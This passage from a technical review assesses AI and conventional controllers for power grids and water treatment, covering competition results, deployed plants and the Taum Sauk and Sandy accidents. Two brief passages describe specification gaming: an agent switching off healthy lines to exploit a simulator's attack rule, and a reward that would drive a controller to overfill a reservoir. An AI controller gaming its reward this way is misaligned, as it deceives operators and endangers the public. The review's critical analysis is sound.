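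A learned controller needs measurements, a set of permitted actions, a reward, hard limits, and enough speed to act in time. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) specifies all five for a simulated grid modelled on the north-eastern United States and neighbouring areas.

The controller receives about 700 numbers, including voltages at 140 points, flows on 233 lines and the area control error. It can change the output of 48 generators. Its reward falls as the frequency error, the area control error and fuel costs rise, and falls fastest when a line flow or voltage goes outside its limits. The weights in such a reward need care because, unless the designer rescales the units, an error of 40 MW counts 2,000 times as much as an error of 0.02 Hz.

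The controller is a Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as a language model but predicts generator settings instead of words. Shamseldein trained it on 12 hours of simulated operation by a conventional controller, with random variation added to that controller's actions. The training records link each situation and action to the reward that followed. When the network is running, it is given a target reward higher than is typical in the records and predicts the actions that would go with it. This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL) that needs no trial and error on a live grid.

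A safety gate then checks each proposal by estimating the new line flows and simulating the frequency for the next second. If either check fails, conventional AGC takes over. The whole cycle takes about 10 milliseconds, while a grid operator's measurements typically arrive every two to four seconds.

Shamseldein reports that the controller reduced the accumulated area control error by more than 99%. But the conventional controller accumulated only 0.26 megawatt-seconds of error over a 40-second test, an average of about 6.5 kilowatts, or roughly what three kettles use. Shamseldein acknowledges that the percentage could mislead. The lowest frequency was 59.407 Hz under both controllers, barely above the 59.4 Hz at which the simulated grid starts disconnecting customers.

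Power can swing back and forth between regions after a disturbance, and the learned controller was worse than the conventional one at damping these swings. Shamseldein argues that the standard stability analysis can't represent the learned controller properly, but damping was also weaker in the simulated tests. The safety gate can't detect the swings because it treats all the generators as one large machine.

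The controller also worked only on a grid much like the one in its training data. Shamseldein had trained it on a version of the grid with reduced inertia, where the gate rejected 1.6% of its proposals, compared with 99.9% at the original inertia. The fallback, conventional AGC, kept the simulated grid safe, but it was then providing nearly all the control. An operator who looked only at the frequency would not notice that the AI was contributing almost nothing, so the rejection rate needs its own alarm.

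Some limits were too loose to be very meaningful. The gate allows a generator to change by 300 MW in a tenth of a second, while the plant in PJM's earlier example could manage 2 MW a minute. When Shamseldein simulated the loss of 20 important lines, the power-flow program failed to find a solution for 19 of them, so the results provide little evidence about the emergencies that matter most. The study is useful as a specification, but it does not yet justify replacing AGC.

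### Network switching in competitions

Network switching attracts more reinforcement learning research because it involves so many choices. A substation with ten connections and two busbars, the conductors that join them, has 512 distinct arrangements (2¹⁰ / 2), too many for an operator to try while a line is overheating.

The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions turned grid operation into a game. A controller has to keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks while demand and weather change and lines fail. It can act every five minutes. A line that stays overloaded disconnects, which pushes its power onto other lines and may start a blackout.

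*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces how the leading methods changed over the competitions, which ran yearly from 2019 to 2023. The top agent in 2019 combined RL with imitation of good examples. The 2022 winner used tree search, which simulates several moves ahead, and leading agents in 2023 combined RL with hand-written rules. Even the early agents relied on some engineering, acting only when a line came close to its limit and simulating the few most promising actions before choosing one.

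Zetto and colleagues studied an agent based on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. When a line reaches 98% of its limit, the agent simulates up to 250 sequences of switching actions and prefers the one that keeps the grid running longest. The agent's neural network learns from these searches.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tried to avoid most of the simulation. Their agent uses one neural network to predict how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each action. The agent keeps up to 512 of the safest-looking actions, and a second network helps choose among them.

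The best recent result on a large grid came from a controller that didn't depend on learning. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues entered it in a new edition of the competition and describe it in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026). The controller uses simplified physics to find promising actions, simulates each for the next ten minutes, and picks the one with the lowest cost. It can also adjust generators and batteries.

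In the table, a bus is a point where lines and plants connect, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard RL method.

| Controller | Buses | Survival | Baselines | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues: RL with tree search | 14 | 98.4% of 28 days, on average | Doing nothing 10.5%; improved PPO 91.8% | Up to 250 simulated sequences |
| Dogoulis and Cordy: RL with predicted overloads | 14 | 100% of 7 days | PPO 83%; simulating every action 100% | 0.03 ms |
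| Same method | 36 | 88% of 7 days | PPO 69% | 0.9 ms |
| Same method | 118 | 22% of 7 days | PPO 6%; specialised agent 36% | 32 ms |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues: optimisation and simulation | 118 | Completed 189 of 208 weeks | Doing nothing completed 152 of 764 in separate tests | Under 0.77 s for 99% of decisions |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Dogoulis and Cordy used only five test weeks per grid and allowed one switching action at a time, a limit that made the largest grid harder to manage. The specialised agent in their comparison is derived from a 2023 winner.

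Survival percentages also make blackouts look rarer than they are, because a run that collapses partway through still gets credit for the time it survived. If every failed run had collapsed halfway through, an average of 98.4% would mean that about 3% of runs failed. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' system failed to complete 19 of its 208 weeks, or one in 11. No real operator could accept a collapse every 11 weeks, though the organisers make these weeks unusually difficult.

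On the 118-bus grid, the agent by Dogoulis and Cordy lasted about 36 hours on average, compared with about 60 hours for the specialised agent. They stress that their agent made decisions 2.5 times faster. But the specialised agent's extra 24 hours of operation are clearly more valuable than a saving of 49 milliseconds, which makes no practical difference when decisions are five minutes apart.

### Whether the learning helps

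Two of these studies give reasons to doubt that the agents' performance comes mainly from learning. Zetto and colleagues found that their tree search did almost as well without a neural network to guide it, and needed less training. A simple reward for keeping the grid running worked better than more elaborate ones, and an agent that received only line loads learned faster than one that received every measurement. They conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient" and suggest that much of the performance may come from search and physics-based rules.

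Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested neural networks in three roles. One that proposed extra actions produced no detectable improvement, and one that ranked actions only matched their hand-written formula. A third, which chose actions directly, performed worse after training than before. They caution that these results apply to the models they tried, not to learned control in general.

The best argument for learning is its speed on large grids. Real transmission networks have thousands of buses, and simulating every option takes longer as a network grows. On the 36-bus grid, trying every action took 184 milliseconds, while the learned shortcut took less than one. That difference doesn't matter at this size, but it could on a national grid. Supporters now need to show that a learned controller still makes good decisions on a grid where search is too slow.

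A simulator can also reward tricks that would fail on a real grid. In the 2026 competition, a simulated attacker disconnects lines but cancels its attack on a region if one of its target lines there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore kept one such line in each region switched off where possible. Across 764 local tests, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706. Switching off healthy lines would not stop a storm from damaging others, and it would leave a real grid weaker. The researchers explain the trick and measure its effect, but an RL agent could learn it without anyone noticing.

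Data quality also matters. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave controllers inaccurate demand figures on a simplified 36-substation grid. Combining forecasts with new measurements improved the results of a trained RL controller, especially when the errors were larger than in training. It also helped a controller that followed a fixed rule, so an operator may gain from better data without installing AI.

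Bad data is a practical problem in live control rooms. ERCOT found that most price anomalies in its Texas market came from faulty inputs to the five-minute dispatch, and that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. A closed-loop controller would act on such an error every five minutes.

Live switching tools mostly advise control-room staff. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States using partly developed tools, with savings of up to $100 million. NESO considers the technology to be at an early stage.

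### France's automatic zone controllers

RTE's zone controllers, known by the French abbreviation NAZA, are one of the clearest examples of a newer system that acts without approval. They manage local networks where wind and solar farms sometimes produce more than the lines can carry. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes closed-loop control of about ten substations at a time, with actions that take seconds.

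The method is model predictive control, a form of conventional automation. The controller uses an explicit model of the local network to predict the effects of possible actions, applies the best one, measures the result and calculates again. Suppose a line with a 100 MW limit is carrying 108 MW, and the model predicts that each megawatt cut at a nearby wind farm takes 0.8 MW off the line. The controller cuts 10 MW. If the next measurement shows 101 MW because the model was slightly wrong, the controller cuts another 1.25 MW, and engineers can check both calculations by hand.

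These controllers save money by letting RTE avoid building lines that would be full for only a few hours a year. RTE instead pays producers for the output they lose. According to the French energy regulator CRE's *Rapport Indicateurs smartgrids 2025* (2025), this approach to sizing the network made room for 18 GW of extra capacity between 2021 and 2024. It avoided about €1.8 billion of investment, while the lost output cost about €15 million a year. These figures cover the whole policy, so the controllers account for only part of the benefit.

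The number of zone controllers in service rose from three at the end of 2022 to 15 at the end of 2024. CRE set targets of 10 more in 2025, 10 in 2026, 15 in 2027 and 15 in 2028. If RTE meets them all, it will have 65.

The controllers can reduce output only at sites that accept remote commands. The capacity of small solar installations on the low-voltage network grew from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024, and most of them lack the equipment to receive these commands. In some places, the sites RTE can control no longer produce enough power for cuts in their output to clear an overload. CRE also gave RTE until January 2026 to make its controllers compatible with a similar scheme run by Enedis, the main distribution company. Without coordination, both systems might cut output to solve the same problem.

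### Voltage control in Jiangsu

The best-known attempt to use RL in a real control centre began in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) presented the idea in June 2019 as AI-based autonomous dispatch and control. Shi and Wang also worked on the agent that led the first L2RPN competition.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes the resulting prototype. The developers installed it in the control centre of Jiangsu's state-owned power company, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. Its task was to keep voltages within range and reduce the energy lost in transmission without overloading lines. The trained agents produced an action in less than 20 milliseconds.

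The Jiangsu prototype shows that an RL controller can work with live data at the pace of a control room. But the evidence is largely numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which could also be run in shadow or advisory mode, so it doesn't establish that the prototype changed voltages without approval. Anyone who cites Jiangsu as a precedent for closed-loop RL should ask for a log of the commands the prototype sent and who approved them.

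Researchers using data from the same control centre later found that a controller trained to imitate good examples, without RL, was also effective. There is no good evidence that successors have been widely deployed. Shamseldein writes that deep RL in real control rooms "remains virtually non-existent". ERCOT lists voltage and frequency control among possible uses of RL, but the machine learning it has deployed is for forecasting battery charge and the power use of large flexible customers.

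Voltage is still a sensible place to try learned control, because operators can usually reverse a wrong action if they catch it early.

### Automatic fault isolation

Many distribution companies let software restore power after a fault. Suppose a line serves 1,000 customers in four equal sections, and a tree falls on the second. The circuit breaker at the substation trips and everyone loses power. Sensors show that the fault current passed through the first section but not the third, so the software opens the switches on both sides of the second. It then recloses the breaker to restore the first section, and connects the third and fourth to a neighbouring line. The 250 customers on the second section still have to wait for a crew.

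The software usually follows a fixed set of rules or solves a small optimisation. It has to check that the neighbouring line can carry the last two sections before connecting them. If together they need 1.2 MW and the line has 1 MW to spare, the software should restore only one section. Staff also have to block automatic switching wherever crews are working, because a reclosed breaker could kill someone.

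The method depends on remote-controlled switches. On each of the French distribution networks that CRE tracks, fewer than about one in seven local substations had them, according to its data up to 2024. Companies install them where the number of customers and the risk of faults justify the cost.

At present, AI mainly locates faults. Enedis uses CARTOLINE HTA in all 25 of its regions to estimate where faults are on overhead medium-voltage lines. It grew out of an AI tool that CRE describes as a decision aid for the low-voltage network. A wrong estimate might send a crew to the wrong place, but it wouldn't put power back on a damaged line.

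### Batteries and home devices

Batteries already balance the French grid on a large scale without a person approving each action. RTE says they cover 40% to 50% of its primary reserve, a service that only conventional power plants provided ten years ago. By 2024, batteries totalling 689 MW had qualified to provide it, according to CRE. That is enough to cover both the 486 MW France needs and the additional 110 to 145 MW it can export.

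A fixed rule is enough to control how a battery responds when grid frequency falls. The rule can raise the battery's output in proportion to the drop, so a 10 MW battery that delivers full power when the frequency is 0.2 Hz low delivers 1 MW when it is 0.02 Hz low. The rule needs only a frequency measurement, so it works even if the connection to the control centre fails. Its main limit is stored energy, since an empty battery can't respond to a low frequency. Forecasting software can help by deciding when to recharge.

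Batteries have made less progress in AGC and in relieving overloaded lines. They provide about 8% of the power that RTE calls on for its secondary reserve, which AGC controls. For overloaded lines, RTE planned a trial called Ringo, with three automated battery systems totaling 32 MW and 98 MWh, enough for about three hours at full power (Colthorpe, *France’s grid battery ’experiments’ take aim at creating market fit*). At least one came online (Colthorpe, *French grid operator’s ‘software-controlled battery experiment’ begins*).

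A newer trial would let a battery help set the local voltage and frequency instead of just following them, which could replace some of the stability that large spinning generators provide. Energy-Storage.news' *Neoen and French TSO to trial grid-forming services with retrofitted BESS* (2026) describes a plan to test this in Brittany for at least a year from the second half of 2026. Such a battery acts autonomously but does not necessarily use AI.

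Automated control of home devices is older than most of this equipment. Since the 1980s, France has used a signal or timer to switch on household water heaters at night, when demand is low, so that the water is hot by morning. RTE says that this and adjusting the output of nuclear plants are still the country's main sources of flexibility.

Homes still provide only small amounts of the faster services. In 2024, scattered small sites had qualified to provide 14 MW of primary reserve and 18 MW of secondary reserve. Electric-vehicle chargers had qualified for only 0.1 MW, although CRE considers the technology ready. A much larger scheme, which lets customers of all kinds sell reductions or shifts in demand, had 10.9 GW of qualified capacity in 2024 but delivered only 56 GWh, equivalent to about five hours at full capacity.

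The software that controls these devices needs current data on what each one can do. A thousand home batteries of 5 kilowatts each should provide 5 megawatts, but if a fifth are empty or offline, the grid gets only 4. Electric car owners may also override a command because they need to drive in the morning. Machine learning could predict these shortfalls better than a fixed allowance. A separate danger is that large numbers of devices reacting alike can cause a new imbalance.

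### What current systems meet

The table adds two requirements to the five that Shamseldein's controller illustrated. Any closed-loop system also needs a fallback and evidence from live operation.

| Requirement | RTE zone controllers | Jiangsu RL prototype | Decision Transformer | L2RPN agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable observations | Live data from about ten substations | Live data every five minutes | Simulated; not tested with late or corrupted data | Simulated, mostly exact |
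| Limited set of actions | Yes, within one zone | Yes, for voltage | Yes, output of 48 generators | Yes, though the set can be very large |
| Suitable goal or reward | Explicit model and targets | Voltage and energy losses | Mostly improves an error that was already tiny | Survival in a simulator with exploitable rules |
| Independent hard limits | Substation protection | Not established | Safety gate that can't detect regional swings | Simulated protection only |
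| Fast enough | Yes, seconds | Yes, under 20 ms | Yes, about 10 ms | Yes, well within five minutes |
| Working fallback | Conventional controls and staff | Existing voltage controls | Conventional AGC, in simulation | Usually none in the tests |
| Live closed-loop evidence | Yes, 15 in service by the end of 2024 | Not established | No | No |

Every system in the table is fast enough, so a vendor's claim about decision speed should carry little weight. The learned controllers fall short mainly on realistic data, independent limits and evidence from live use. An operator with overloaded local lines can already install a conventional controller that meets all seven requirements. For now, a learned controller makes more sense where a conventional one has been tried and has measurably fallen short.

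## Letting AI control pumps, valves and dosing

Learned controllers are further along in water systems than on the grid. Several already change settings in working treatment plants without anyone approving each change, mostly to save electricity and chemicals. Tanks and treatment basins respond slowly, so there is often time to catch a mistake, but a valve that closes too fast can burst a pipe within seconds.

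The AI usually works above the existing controls, sending setpoints to a PLC or other local controller. The measurements it needs and the time it has to wait for a result depend on the task.

| Task | Measurements | Action | Delay before the effect shows | Hard limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling pumps and tanks | Tank levels, flows, pump status, demand forecast, electricity price | Start, stop or change the speed of pumps | Seconds for pressure, minutes to hours for tank level | Lowest and highest level, motor starts per hour, time water spends in the tank |
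| Regulating pressure | Pressure at the valve and at the highest customer, flow | Change the valve's pressure setpoint | Seconds, then up to a few minutes to settle | Minimum for customers and firefighting, maximum for the pipes, speed of the valve |
| Aerating wastewater | Oxygen, ammonium, flow, temperature | Change the oxygen setpoint or blower speed | Minutes for oxygen, hours for ammonium | Minimum oxygen, discharge permit |
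| Dosing chemicals | Cloudiness, acidity, organic carbon, filter pressure | Change the dosing pump's rate | Minutes to months | Lowest and highest dose, no dosing unless water is flowing |

### Scheduling pumps and tanks

A tank lets a utility pump water when electricity is cheap and use it later. Suppose pumping takes 0.4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour by day and 10 cents at night. Pumping 1,000 cubic metres at night instead of during the day then saves $40.

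The tank in the earlier examples holds 2,000 cubic metres, so emptying it every day and refilling it every night would save $80 a day. But staff needed the alarm at 1,200 cubic metres to have time to deal with a failed pump. That leaves 800 cubic metres for the scheduler to use, which saves $32 a day. The utility gives up the other $48 to keep that response time. The electricity bill doesn't include the value of the reserve, so an optimiser will use it up unless someone sets 1,200 cubic metres as a hard minimum.

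The schedule also needs a cap on motor starts. A controller that replans every five minutes could otherwise start the same pump six times an hour, and frequent starts overheat large motors.

Conventional optimisation suits this task well, because a tank's level is easy to calculate from what flows in and out. Machine learning can help by forecasting demand. Reinforcement learning (RL) becomes more attractive when many structures interact and the weather matters. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes an RL controller for 14 gates between the sea and a fjord on Denmark's west coast. Its developers have it learn on a digital twin, because trial and error on the real gates would mean making bad decisions there. The controller plans three days ahead and starts learning a new strategy whenever a new forecast arrives. The twin has to estimate the water level in the fjord, so any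 error in that estimate affects every strategy the controller learns.

### Regulating pressure

Suppose a valve feeds a district at 4 bar. The highest customer is 15 metres above it, which reduces the pressure by about 1.5 bar, and friction in the pipes reduces it by another 1 bar at breakfast but only 0.3 bar at night. That customer gets 1.5 bar at breakfast and 2.2 bar at night. If the minimum acceptable pressure is 1.5 bar, the utility can lower the valve's setpoint by 0.7 bar overnight, which cuts leakage and strain on the pipes.

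A timetable with two settings captures most of that benefit, so a learned controller has to beat the timetable, not just a fixed valve. It might do so on unusual days such as public holidays. It also has to handle a fire at 3 am, when an open hydrant increases the flow and therefore the pressure lost to friction. If the controller loses the signal from the highest customer, it should return to 4 bar, because too much pressure for one night does less harm than too little during a fire.

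How quickly it may return depends on the pipe. A pipe 2 km long and 30 cm across holds about 140 tonnes of water. If the water is moving at 1 metre per second and a valve stops it abruptly, the water nearest the valve stops first and is squeezed by the water behind it. The resulting pressure wave travels back up the pipe at roughly 1,000 metres per second, though more slowly in plastic. The size of the surge is:

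pressure surge = water density × wave speed × change in velocity

Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, so the pressure rise is 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar. A main that normally runs at 5 bar would briefly reach 15 bar.

The wave takes two seconds to reach the reservoir at the other end, where it reflects as a wave of lower pressure, and two more to return. Until then nothing relieves the pressure at the valve, so any closure that finishes within about four seconds (2 × length / wave speed) produces the full 10 bar. If the flow falls steadily over a longer time, the peak is roughly 10 bar × 4 / closing time in seconds. Closing over 20 seconds gives 2 bar, and over 40 seconds gives 1 bar.

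Engineers can turn this into limits for a controller. If the pipe can stand a surge of 2 bar, the controller may change the water's velocity by no more than 0.2 metres per second in any four seconds. A real network has branches and pumps that also reflect waves, so the final limits should come from a surge simulation of that network.

The valve has to slow down as it closes, not just stay under a speed limit, because many valves barely reduce the flow until they are nearly shut. Suppose the last fifth of the valve's travel stops 80% of the flow. Closing it at a constant speed over 20 seconds then slows the water by 0.8 metres per second in the last four seconds, and the surge is 8 bar instead of 2.

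Small valve movements can also add up. Ten cuts in flow speed of 0.1 metres per second within four seconds have the same effect as slamming the valve shut. A controller that opens and closes the valve in time with the returning pressure waves can make them grow, even if each movement is within its limit. The controller therefore needs a minimum wait before it reverses the valve's direction.

These limits belong in the local controller or the valve's gearing, where the AI can't change them. A penalty for surges in an RL reward would be a poor substitute, because SCADA often records pressure no more than once a minute, so a four-second surge may never appear in the data the AI learns from. The limits cover only the AI's own moves, so the pipe still needs surge protection whatever controls the valve. A power cut can stop a pump almost at once, and the pressure behind the moving water may then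 drop far enough to draw dirty groundwater in through cracks.

### Setting aeration and chemical doses

Wastewater plants blow air into tanks so that bacteria can break down ammonium and other pollutants. Too little air leaves ammonium in the discharged water, and too much wastes electricity. An oxygen sensor shows the effect of adjusting a blower within minutes, but the ammonium leaving the plant may take hours to change.

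Drinking-water plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so filters can catch it. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied a Canadian plant where the dose typically changed at most once a day. Changing the dose affected the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, while too much coagulant could make the filter less efficient over months.

A fast controller can easily overshoot with delays like these. Suppose it raises the dose by 1 milligram per litre every five minutes until the water improves. By the time the first increase shows an effect, the controller has made six, when one might have been enough. As with the valve, changes made before the effect is visible add up, so the limit should apply to the total change within one delay, which is four seconds for the valve and 30 minutes for this filter.

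A cap of 1 milligram per litre every 30 minutes also slows the response to sudden changes. If a storm muddies the river and the plant needs 8 milligrams per litre more, the controller takes about four hours to reach that dose. One solution is for engineers to approve a fixed rule in advance that raises the dose directly when the incoming water turns cloudy. The AI then makes only small adjustments to the dose set by the rule.

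The slow damage to filters needs its own limit, because a reward based on today's water and chemical costs won't include it. Janjua and colleagues found that sensors get dirty and that their readings shift when staff clean them. The valid range of readings also changes when the plant runs water backwards to wash its filters. A dosing controller should hold its last safe setting during cleaning and washing, or it may respond to a change in the readings that doesn't reflect a change in the water.

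### Results from working plants

In the longest documented run, the AI only advised operators. *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models* (Martinez, Registe and Rickermann, 2025) describes 15 machine learning models that the engineering company Jacobs installed at eight water and wastewater plants. The first, in Tucson, Arizona, recommended aeration settings from April 2022 until July 2024, when plant maintenance took it offline. Operators used its advice 65% of the time, and Jacobs estimates that it cut power use by 15% to 20%.

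That estimate may be an average over the whole 27 months, in which case the saving while operators followed the advice was about 23% to 31%. Or it may apply only to the times they followed it, in which case the overall saving was about 10% to 13%. Operators may also have accepted the advice mainly on easy days. A plant could settle both questions by using the advice on randomly chosen days and comparing electricity use on those days with use on the others.

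Across all eight plants, operators carried out 54% of the recommendations, which saved an estimated $1.5 million. The data connection runs one way, out of the plant, so the models can't move equipment even if someone tampers with them. The other 46% would be worth studying before anyone let such a model act alone, because operators may have been busy or may have had information the model lacked.

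In South Korea, an AI controlled the aeration itself. *Real-scale demonstration of digital twins-based aeration control policy optimization* (Heo, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin of a full-scale process that removes nitrogen from concentrated wastewater. The team used the twin to develop a controller with a method inspired by RL. The controller held the ratio of nitrite to ammonium at its target of 1.1 and used 16.7% less electricity while treating about 400 cubic metres a day. That is roughly 1% of the flow at the smallest Jacobs plant, so the result doesn't show that the method works at city scale. The paper puts the saving at $19,724 a year. Before relying on that figure, a buyer should ask how many seasons the trial covered and what the 16.7% was measured against.

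The Rennes trial in France was larger, and the AI there changed setpoints. According to Isle Utilities' *Cutting Wastewater GHGs*, sensors in the aeration tanks tracked nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, and software from Purecontrol then issued new aeration setpoints every minute. The utility chose whether the software put cost or emissions first. Isle, which runs the programme that supported the trial, reports electricity savings of about 20% and nearly 25,000 tonnes of avoided emissions, measured as carbon dioxide. It doesn't give the trial's length or baseline, or say which priority was set when each figure was achieved. The utility extended the contract to 2028 and added two more plants, which suggests that it was satisfied.

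Some larger figures are only targets. Moeller's *Crossing the Finish Line* lists a 44% cut in aeration energy as a potential impact of a US project, although the goal for that process was a 20% saving in energy, methanol or both.

### From prediction to control in Drayton Valley

The best example of a gradual handover is in Drayton Valley, a town in Alberta, Canada. The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020) describes the first step, a plan to build a miniature treatment plant inside the town's real one so that researchers could try reinforcement learning on it.

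The 2023 study by Janjua and colleagues, from the same university, tested software that made predictions but did not control the plant. The plant produced 480 sensor values a second. The researchers had no accurate simulator, so they trained the software on past records and then let it keep learning from live data. It predicted better than a version that stopped learning, because the river changed with the seasons, especially during the spring thaw.

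Martha White, one of the study's authors, co-founded RLCore, which now sells a controller based on RL. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* says the controller changes the dosing setpoints by itself, within limits that operators manage. The company reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* also reports a 13% drop, but in chemical use rather than cost, and adds that the plant wasted 15% less water when washing its filters.

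RLCore compares its system with operators who set the dose by hand. Much of the faster response probably comes from automating the adjustments, which a conventional rule based on the water's cloudiness could also do. To show what the learning adds, the plant would have to alternate weekly between RLCore's system and such a rule.

RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* reports a second result, from a controller that changes how the plant washes its filters. Over ten months, the filters it controlled went from letting water through less easily than a comparison set to letting it through more easily, a gain of 25%. The comparison set makes this better evidence than a before-and-after figure, but another automatic agent ran on that set until September, so the test doesn't show how much the controller improves on ordinary operation.

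In June 2026 RLCore launched RLTune, a general product for dosing, pumping and aeration. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* says RLTune learns from a year or two of past data, then keeps adapting while it runs. It can change doses, pump settings and blower speeds by itself, and operators can take over at any time. RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, said the company keeps operators in control because the world isn't ready for "completely autonomous" AI. As an example, he said operators know that a football game will increase the load, which is information the software lacks.

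RLCore advertises savings of 15% to 25% in chemicals and energy, more than the 13% reported for dosing in Drayton Valley. At the launch, Rao expected a new customer to save 15% to 20% of its power bill, based on a simulation, but said even 5% would be welcome. The technology is active at three water and wastewater sites, according to *From Research to Reality* by Amii, the Alberta institute that supported the research.

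RLTune's continual learning makes it harder to approve than a frozen controller, because its behaviour may change after testing. Janjua and colleagues give a good reason to accept this difficulty, which is that a frozen model gets worse as the river changes. One compromise is to let the controller keep learning, but with fixed limits on the dose and how fast it can change, and with the previous version ready to take over.

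The past data also has gaps. If operators changed the dose once a day, their records contain few examples of what happens when it changes every five minutes, so the controller's early decisions are partly experiments on drinking water. That is acceptable only if every dose within the limits is safe. Choosing settings for the learning process without such experiments is still a research problem. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used data from a municipal water plant to test one method. They call the result a proof of concept, and it covers prediction rather than control.

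| System | What the AI did | Reported result | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs, Tucson | Advised | 15–20% less power over 27 months | Comparison with days when staff ignored the advice |
| Heo and colleagues, South Korea | Controlled aeration | 16.7% less electricity | Length, baseline and a larger plant |
| Purecontrol, Rennes | Changed setpoints every minute | About 20% less electricity | Length, baseline and the mode used |
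| RLCore, Drayton Valley | Changed dosing setpoints within limits | 13% lower chemical cost | Comparison with a conventional automatic rule |

Aeration is a more sensible place to begin than drinking-water dosing, because a poor aeration setting usually wastes power or worsens the discharge over hours, and staff can correct it. Savings are poor evidence about rare failures, and two accidents involving ordinary automation are more useful.

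### Taum Sauk

Taum Sauk is a power plant in Missouri that stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir. The reservoir had no spillway, so only the controls kept it from overflowing. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled it and the dam gave way. Courthouse News reports that more than a billion gallons poured into a state park and injured a family of five, but killed nobody.

The federal energy regulator appointed an independent panel to find the technical causes. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, traced the overfilling to a loose pipe. Sensors inside the pipe calculated the water level from the pressure of the water above them. When the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir in 2004, it didn't bolt the pipe to the wall, because the bolts would have pierced the liner. The flow from the pumps probably pushed the pipe out of line, which pulled the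 sensors up. A sensor that rises by one foot has one foot less water above it, so it reads a foot too low.

Staff noticed the problem more than two months before the accident. In late September they found the water within four inches of the top of the wall, and they added 0.4 feet to the reading. In October they lowered the last pump's shutoff level by two feet, to an elevation of 1,594 feet. The lowest part of the wall was at 1,597 feet, so the new setting allowed for an error of three feet. By 13 December the error was about 4.2 feet, so the pump would stop automatically only at a true level of about 1,598.2 feet, more than a foot above the lowest part of the wall.

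An operator in a distant control room stopped the last pump by hand at 5:15 am, when the level reading was 1,593.7 feet. The panel estimated that water had been running over the wall since about 5:07. The operator was a human on the loop and followed instructions correctly, but the operator's screen showed the same false level that the controller was using.

The backup also failed. Two probes should have stopped the pumps when the water touched them, but both were higher than the lowest part of the wall. Both also had to stay wet for 60 seconds before the pumps would stop. The panel concluded that the water most likely never reached the upper probe.

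An AI that trusted the level reading would have overfilled the reservoir in the same way. It could have caught the error with one of two available checks, comparing the change in level with the amount of water pumped. On the evening before the breach, both pumps ran for 12 minutes, which should have raised the level by about two feet, but the reading stayed flat. The comparison would have exposed the error hours before the overflow.

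The other check was a pressure gauge in the power plant below. At 5:50 am on 13 December, with the pumps off, it showed a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. That was more than 23 hours before the water went over the wall. The gauge was less precise and worked only when the water was still, but it had agreed closely with the reservoir sensors the previous winter.

A machine-learning anomaly detector might have done worse than either check. The readings had been erratic since early August, so a model trained on that autumn's data could have classified them as normal.

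The controller would also have needed permission to stop pumping when its measurements disagreed, and a goal that didn't discourage it from doing so. The Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* says the company filled the reservoir as high as possible because every foot of water was worth money. An RL controller rewarded for stored energy would have had the same incentive. If the reward depended on the true amount of water stored, a sensor that read low would have raised the controller's score until the reservoir overflowed.

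Better detection would not have been enough if nobody acted on it. According to Water Power Magazine, the Missouri regulator's staff called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company knew the sensors were unreliable and didn't repair them.

### Sandy

In February 2019 a pump fed concentrated fluoride acid into the drinking water of Sandy, Utah, for almost two days. Some samples contained 40 times the federal limit for fluoride, and the water sickened hundreds of residents, according to KSL's *Investigation* (2020).

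Cooper and Wikstrom (2019) reconstructed the events for the city in *Investigation Report*. The acid pump served a well that had not run for more than a year. In December 2018 staff replaced the PLC there, and the pump's control was left in "hand", the manual position. That setting is for calibrating the pump and lets it run when no water is flowing from the well.

The acid pump started at about 6 pm on 5 February, and SCADA had no alarm for that. The next day a snowstorm kept staff from making their usual daily check, and the first complaint about the taste came almost 23 hours after the pump started. On 7 February, after more complaints, an operator used SCADA to check whether the well was running. It wasn't, but SCADA didn't show whether the acid pump was running. A colleague who went to the well that afternoon heard the pump as soon as she opened the door, and unplugged it after it had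 run for almost 44 hours.

It is less certain why the pump started. Cooper and Wikstrom mention a suspected but unconfirmed power cut, though the technical cause was outside their remit. A later engineering review, required by the state and county, attributed the start to the manual setting and a flow switch that should have kept the pump off. Clearing a communication alarm also cleared the switch's alarm, and the pump began to run. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New report investigates causes, response to Sandy over-fluoridation incident last year* (2020) says the review found the switch faulty. KSL says the review found no indication of a fault, but did find that the switch was stuck open and that someone had removed a visual alert.

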